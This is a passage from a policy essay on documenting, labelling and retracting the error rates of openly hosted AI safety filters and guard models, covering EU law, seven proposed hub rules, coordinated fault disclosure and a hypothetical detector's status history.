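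Unlike an author, a hub can make a field compulsory on every page. Hugging Face also maintains the Transformers library, which it could use to show a message to developers who never visit the page. It already scans every file for malware automatically. In the 2026 survey by Ajibode and colleagues, people who build on other people's models wanted mandatory model cards more than any other change. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* proposes a comparable duty for sites that host test datasets.

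A hub can check that an author has filled in an error rate, but it can't easily check that the rate is correct. It also can't track a file once somebody copies it elsewhere, so its rules can cover every download from its own servers but not every user.

No hub could choose a filter for a deployer, because only the deployer knows what its users post, which content it wants to block and how serious each kind of mistake would be. Waibl and colleagues, who call a filter a "supervisor", conclude from their benchmark that "the right supervisor depends on the deployment". They compare a filter that catches 95% of harmful content, and takes three seconds and one dollar per check, with one that catches 90% and takes a tenth of a second and a tenth of a cent. For a site with a million messages a month, the first would cost $1 million a month and the second $1,000.

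ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open-source safety tools, helped OpenAI test gpt-oss-safeguard. Deployers write their own definition of harm for that model, so they should do some of the testing themselves.

Measuring how much a filter misses can require reading thousands of messages, which is realistic for a large platform but not for a volunteer running a forum. Deployers who use a hosted filter may also need the provider's permission to test it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine AI companies have terms of service that either restrict benchmarking or ban competing uses in language broad enough to cover it.

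Each party's duties should depend on what it knows and controls. Authors should report their own tests, hubs should put the report where developers will see it, and deployers should check a sample of their own content. Deciding which of these duties should be compulsory, and for whom, is harder.

### What European law requires now

EU law places most of its duties on companies that sell products and very few on people who give a classifier away.

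The AI Act's rules on reporting accuracy apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and credit decisions. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions for such a system to declare its accuracy and how the provider measured it, and *Article 13* requires them to describe the limits of its performance. An ordinary website's nudity or toxicity filter isn't normally high-risk. Osborne lists spam filters as minimal-risk, so their makers have no such duties.

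A detector that a company sells to schools for catching cheating in exams could be high-risk. In that case the company, as the provider, would have to declare the detector's accuracy.

Even these duties haven't started. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect on July 27 postponed them. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and medical devices.

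The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with each component supplier about the information and help the supplier will give (European Commission, *Article 25*). Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that no other suppliers are exempt.

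Not every free download qualifies for the exemption. The license must let people freely use, modify and redistribute the component, but Google's terms prohibit some uses of ShieldGemma 2. General-purpose AI models don't qualify either, which could affect guard models that can still work as chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Recital 103*, an author can also lose the exemption by charging for technical support, although publishing on an open repository doesn't by itself count as making money from a component.

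The 2026 amendments added something close to a duty to report failures. If a company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes". But the provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. Even when the duty applies, the provider would have to inform only that company, not the public. Free, open-source systems that aren't high-risk are mostly outside the Act, apart from its bans and its transparency rules for systems such as chatbots.

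The Cyber Resilience Act, which deals with the security of products that contain software, applies even less to free classifiers. The European Commission says the act covers free and open-source software only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Hosting software on an open repository doesn't in itself count as making it available on the market, according to Prighter's *Recital 20*, so a hub has no duties under this law just for storing a filter.

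Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, some companies that support free software intended for commercial use count as "stewards". They must have a security policy and report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, but they face no fines. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, summarizes guidance that the Commission adopted in July 2026. A company that offers free and paid versions of a program has a steward's duties for the free one, but an individual who offers both has none. Offering optional paid support doesn't bring free software under this law, although it can end the software's exemption under the AI Act.

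From December 11, 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that builds a free component into its product to check the component with due diligence. This duty usually won't apply to software that a company runs only on its own servers, which is how many websites run their filters. The Act concerns security, not accuracy in general. A prompt-injection detector that misses an attack might create a security problem, but an image filter that misses nudity does not. The European Commission may publish more guidance on how the Act overlaps with the AI Act.

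A hobbyist can therefore publish a free image filter without reporting its error rates, a hub can host it, and a forum can rely on it, normally without any of them breaking either law.

### Seven candidate rules

Stricter requirements would have to come from hubs, large customers or new legislation. Seven rules would address most of the problems with how authors and hubs label these tools.

| Rule | What it would require | Who would carry it out | Main cost |
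|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum failure statement | Error counts and the conditions of the test | Author; the hub checks for blanks | Under an hour, if the tests exist |
| Status | One of four labels, which loading software shows | Author, hub and library maker | One-off engineering |
| Review date | A date by which the author will retest the tool | Author; the hub marks late reviews | A new test |
| Notice to derivatives | A link between a tool's status and the pages of its copies | Hub | One-off engineering |
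| Outside results | Other people's test results on the tool's page | Testers and hub | Screening of submissions |
| Fault record | A public list of reported faults, with the author's answers | Users, author and hub | The author's time |
| Retraction threshold | Fixed grounds for retraction, and a right of reply | Hub or an independent panel | Staff time for each dispute |

### The failure statement

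A minimum failure statement could have five fields: the policy behind the labels, the threshold, the source of the test items, the uses the author advises against, and four counts. The counts would be harmful items caught, harmful items missed, harmless items flagged and harmless items passed. The hub could calculate accuracy, precision and recall from these counts, so an author could no longer publish only the most flattering measure.

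An author who has tested nothing could still publish if the hub accepted "not measured" as an answer, which would help address the objection that people will release fewer tools. There is a precedent in the March 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which, Osborne reports, accepted "none exists" as an answer to whether a model has an acceptable use policy. "Not measured" would also be more informative than the blanks on many cards now, because developers would know that the author has no figures.

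A hub could also exempt tools with fewer than, say, 10,000 monthly downloads. Hritvik7654's detector, with 25 downloads a month, would be exempt, but Falconsai's filter would not. Automatic requests might push a little-used tool over the limit, so authors would need a few months to comply.

The rule would achieve little if most authors wrote "not measured" everywhere. The hub could encourage testing by letting developers search for tools with measured error rates. Authors might also choose easy test items, which a hub would struggle to prove. The field for the items' source would at least help readers see whether the author had tested the tool only on data like its training set.

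### A status that software can read

A status field would need four values with fixed meanings. "Research only" would mean nobody should rely on the tool in a live product. "Supported" would mean the author answers fault reports and has set a date for the next review. "Deprecated" and "retracted" would have their usual meanings.

Several existing tools would be easy to label. OpenAI's GPT-2 output detector would be "research only", since OpenAI considered it too weak to use alone. Meta's first Prompt Guard and the detectors that Protect AI no longer maintains would be "deprecated".

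Where a hub stores a tool's status affects which developers see it. Hugging Face keeps the link to a newer version in the model card, but software can load a tool without reading the card. A warning in the configuration file would reach more developers, but a program pinned to an old commit would keep reading the old file. To reach that program, the hub would have to store the status outside the versioned files, and loading software would have to request it separately. A program that keeps its own copy of the tool could receive the status whenever it checks for updates, but a server with no internet connection would never receive it.

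The label "supported" could give false reassurance, as the "Safe" mark beside scanned files can. So the software should print what the label means, for example "maintained by its author, next review March 2027". Nobody knows yet how many developers would act on this message.

### Keeping the status current

A tool's status becomes outdated if its author loses interest, so a "supported" status should expire. If the author hasn't published a new test by the review date, the hub could automatically change the status to "review overdue", even if the author has disappeared.

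An author might change the date without retesting, so the hub should accept a new date only with new error counts. Rerunning an old test may not be enough. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Orrick, manufacturers can't just repeat unchanged tests and must regularly review whether new threats call for new tests. The same rule would suit prompt-injection detectors, because attackers keep changing their methods. A nudity filter could probably go longer between reviews.

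A review date doesn't help if the author replaces the weights the day after a review. For hosted systems, Abraham and Bucknall propose duties that depend on the kind of change:

- If a model's abilities or refusals shift beyond a set amount, the provider evaluates it again.
- If its answers to a large set of prompts drift, the provider updates the documentation.
- If the provider changes a component, such as a safety classifier, it records the change publicly within a fixed time.

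Their limits are only illustrative, and they leave openly released models to future work. But part of the idea would be easy to apply on a hub. The hub can detect a changed weight file by its hash, and could then reset the error counts to "not measured" until the author retests. Authors who had only converted the file to another format would need a way to declare that the tool's output is the same.

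### Passing notices to copies

Hugging Face already has a field for naming the model that another was derived from. It also distinguishes between compressed versions, retrained versions, adapters (small add-ons to a model) and merges of several models. A hub could use these categories to decide what to pass on from a model to its derivatives.

A compressed copy should receive the original's status automatically, because it probably has the same faults. HikmaAI's copy of Protect AI's detector would then show that Protect AI no longer maintains the original. Compression can also add errors, and Hugging Face advises authors of compressed versions to document any differences in performance.

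A retrained version needs a more cautious notice, since retraining may have fixed the fault. For example, Storey and McCardle's retrained version of the same detector caught far more attacks in their test than the original did. The page for their version could say that the original is deprecated, and they could reply that they have retested theirs.

Some authors leave the field for the original model blank. The hub could still find exact copies by comparing file hashes, but this would miss compressed or retrained versions because their hashes differ. A hub cannot control catalogues such as Microsoft's. It can only publish all statuses in a form that other sites can download, and those sites may not use them.

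### Results from outsiders

Hugging Face lets anyone submit a test result for any model, as long as the test uses one of its supported benchmark datasets. The result appears on the model's page with a "community" badge. Each entry records the dataset, score, date and source. A hub could extend this to safety tools with modest changes. Each entry would need the false-positive and false-negative rates and the threshold used to measure them, and testers would have to declare any competing product.

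BELLS-O, the independent benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, could supply some of the first results. They point out that an earlier index of 24 systems came from a vendor whose own products topped most of its categories. Publishing vendors' results with the conflict of interest stated beside them is better than banning their tests, because those tests have exposed serious weaknesses in free filters.

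Safety tests are easier to repeat on models from a hub than on hosted models that companies sell access to. On a hub, a tester can record the commit, and anyone can download the same files and repeat the test. Abraham and Bucknall tried to match nine companies' published safety evaluations to the models that customers receive. Only Anthropic even partly identified the exact version it had tested, and no company gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the tested model.

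Authors will try to do well on any benchmark that affects their tool's page. A filter trained on the benchmark's prompts could score very well and still miss everything else. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, but concede that neither would fully solve the problem.

### Reporting faults without helping attackers

Developers can already report a fault in the Community tab of a model's page, where reports are mixed with requests for help and general discussion. A fault record would list them separately. Each entry would give the affected version, the kind of content, the number of errors and whether the author has confirmed, disputed or fixed the fault. Authors could reply to an entry but not delete it.

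Most faults would be safe to publish at once. For example, a report that a filter flags female nudes more often than male ones would hardly help an attacker. Coordinated disclosure helps with more sensitive reports, such as those that include examples of harmful content the filter misses.

In coordinated disclosure, a tester reports a fault privately to the people who can fix it and publishes after an agreed time, often 90 days in software security. Someone testing a filter could send examples of the fault to the filter's author and later publish only the category and error rate. Waibl and colleagues similarly publish their results openly but restrict access to their datasets, one of which contains harmful answers from language models.

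The process suits filters less well than ordinary software, because a programmer can often fix a bug in a few days, while fixing a filter may require new training data that its author might not have. The deadline should still apply, or an author could keep a fault secret by never answering. During the delay, deployers would be relying on a filter without knowing about its fault. If attackers are already exploiting the fault, the tester should publish the error rate immediately.

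The EU's Cyber Resilience Act partly supports this process by requiring the manufacturers it covers to report vulnerabilities in the components they use to those components' maintainers. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, writes in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* that manufacturers can share their fixes through established coordinated disclosure processes.

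Testers of hosted filters may also need legal protection. Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbor for good-faith benchmarking, which could require testers to explain their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial aim. The last condition would probably exclude vendors' tests, such as those by Fomin and the makers of KidsNanny. For safety tools, it would be better to require testers to declare their interests.

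### Retraction against an author's wishes

An author can retract a tool at any time. The difficult cases are those in which outside tests contradict a published score and the author won't change it. A fixed threshold would make the hub's decision more predictable. Suppose an author reports that a tool misses a share *p* of harmful items, and an outside test on *n* harmful items finds that it misses a share *q*. The hub could treat the published score as contradicted if

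*q* − 1.96 × √[*q*(1 − *q*) / *n*] > 2*p*.

The left side is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the outside result, so the rule requires clear evidence that the miss rate is more than twice the published one. A minimum gap of, say, five percentage points would protect authors whose published rate is tiny. The hub could retract the score after two separate teams, neither with a competing product, found such a gap using content within the tool's stated scope. The same rule could apply to false alarms.

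This rule depends on the failure statement. Falconsai hasn't published a miss rate for its filter, so there is no *p* to contradict, and other authors could avoid retraction in the same way. KidsNanny's makers tested the filter and found a high miss rate. That result belongs on the filter's page, with a request for Falconsai to reply, but a single test by a competitor doesn't justify a retraction.

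Someone still has to decide whether a test was within the tool's scope, which can depend on contested ideas about what is harmful. Hub staff are poorly placed to decide this, and a hub that wrongly retracts a score might face a lawsuit. A small panel of researchers and deployers would be more credible, at least for the most downloaded tools, provided its members declared their interests.

The author should have about 30 days to reply before a decision, and the hub should show the reply beside the result. In many cases the author could end the dispute by correcting the card. Protect AI, for example, later measured a lower score for its first detector and could add that score to the detector's card without involving a panel.

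### An invented status record

Plover is a hypothetical tool that detects threats in English chat messages. Its author tests it on messages from gaming forums before releasing it. Six months later, a university team tests it on messages from school chat groups.

| | Release, March 2027 | After the outside test, September 2027 | Deprecation, February 2028 | Retraction, June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
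| Status | Supported | Supported, score disputed | Deprecated | Retracted |
| Threats missed, author's test | 160 of 2,000 (8%) | 160 of 2,000 (8%) | 160 of 2,000 (8%) | Figure retracted |
| Threats missed, outside test | None yet | 210 of 500 (42%) | 210 of 500 (42%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |
| Next review | March 2028 | December 2027 | None | None |
| Message at loading | "Maintained by its author" | "Outside test found 42% of threats missed" | "Use Plover 2 instead" | "Do not rely on this tool or its published score" |

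The outside result easily passes the threshold, because the lower end of its confidence interval is about 38% and twice the published rate is only 16%. But it is only one test, so the hub doesn't retract the score. The author replies that Plover's training data contained very little teenage slang, and adds school chats to the list of unsuitable uses. A school with 50 threats a day would have expected, based on the published rate, that Plover would miss 4 of them, and can now see that 21 is more likely.

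In February 2028 the author releases Plover 2, which misses 60 of the same 500 threats (12%), and deprecates the original. The status of compressed copies of Plover on the hub also changes to "deprecated". The pages of retrained versions show a notice linking to the record.

Four months later, the author discovers that 1,200 of the 2,000 threats in the original test were also in the training data. Plover missed 8 of those, but it missed 152 (19%) of the other 800. The author retracts the 8% figure and explains why, without waiting for a second outside test. The files stay available for researchers, and programs already using Plover keep running but print the new message each time they contact the hub.

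Between September and February, Plover's status in the record still includes the word "supported", although the tool misses 42% of threats in school chats. A developer who saw only the status could easily misjudge the tool, so the message shown at loading has to include the outside result. A company that saved the files in March 2027 and never contacted the hub again would see none of these messages, and might still be planning around a miss rate of 8%.
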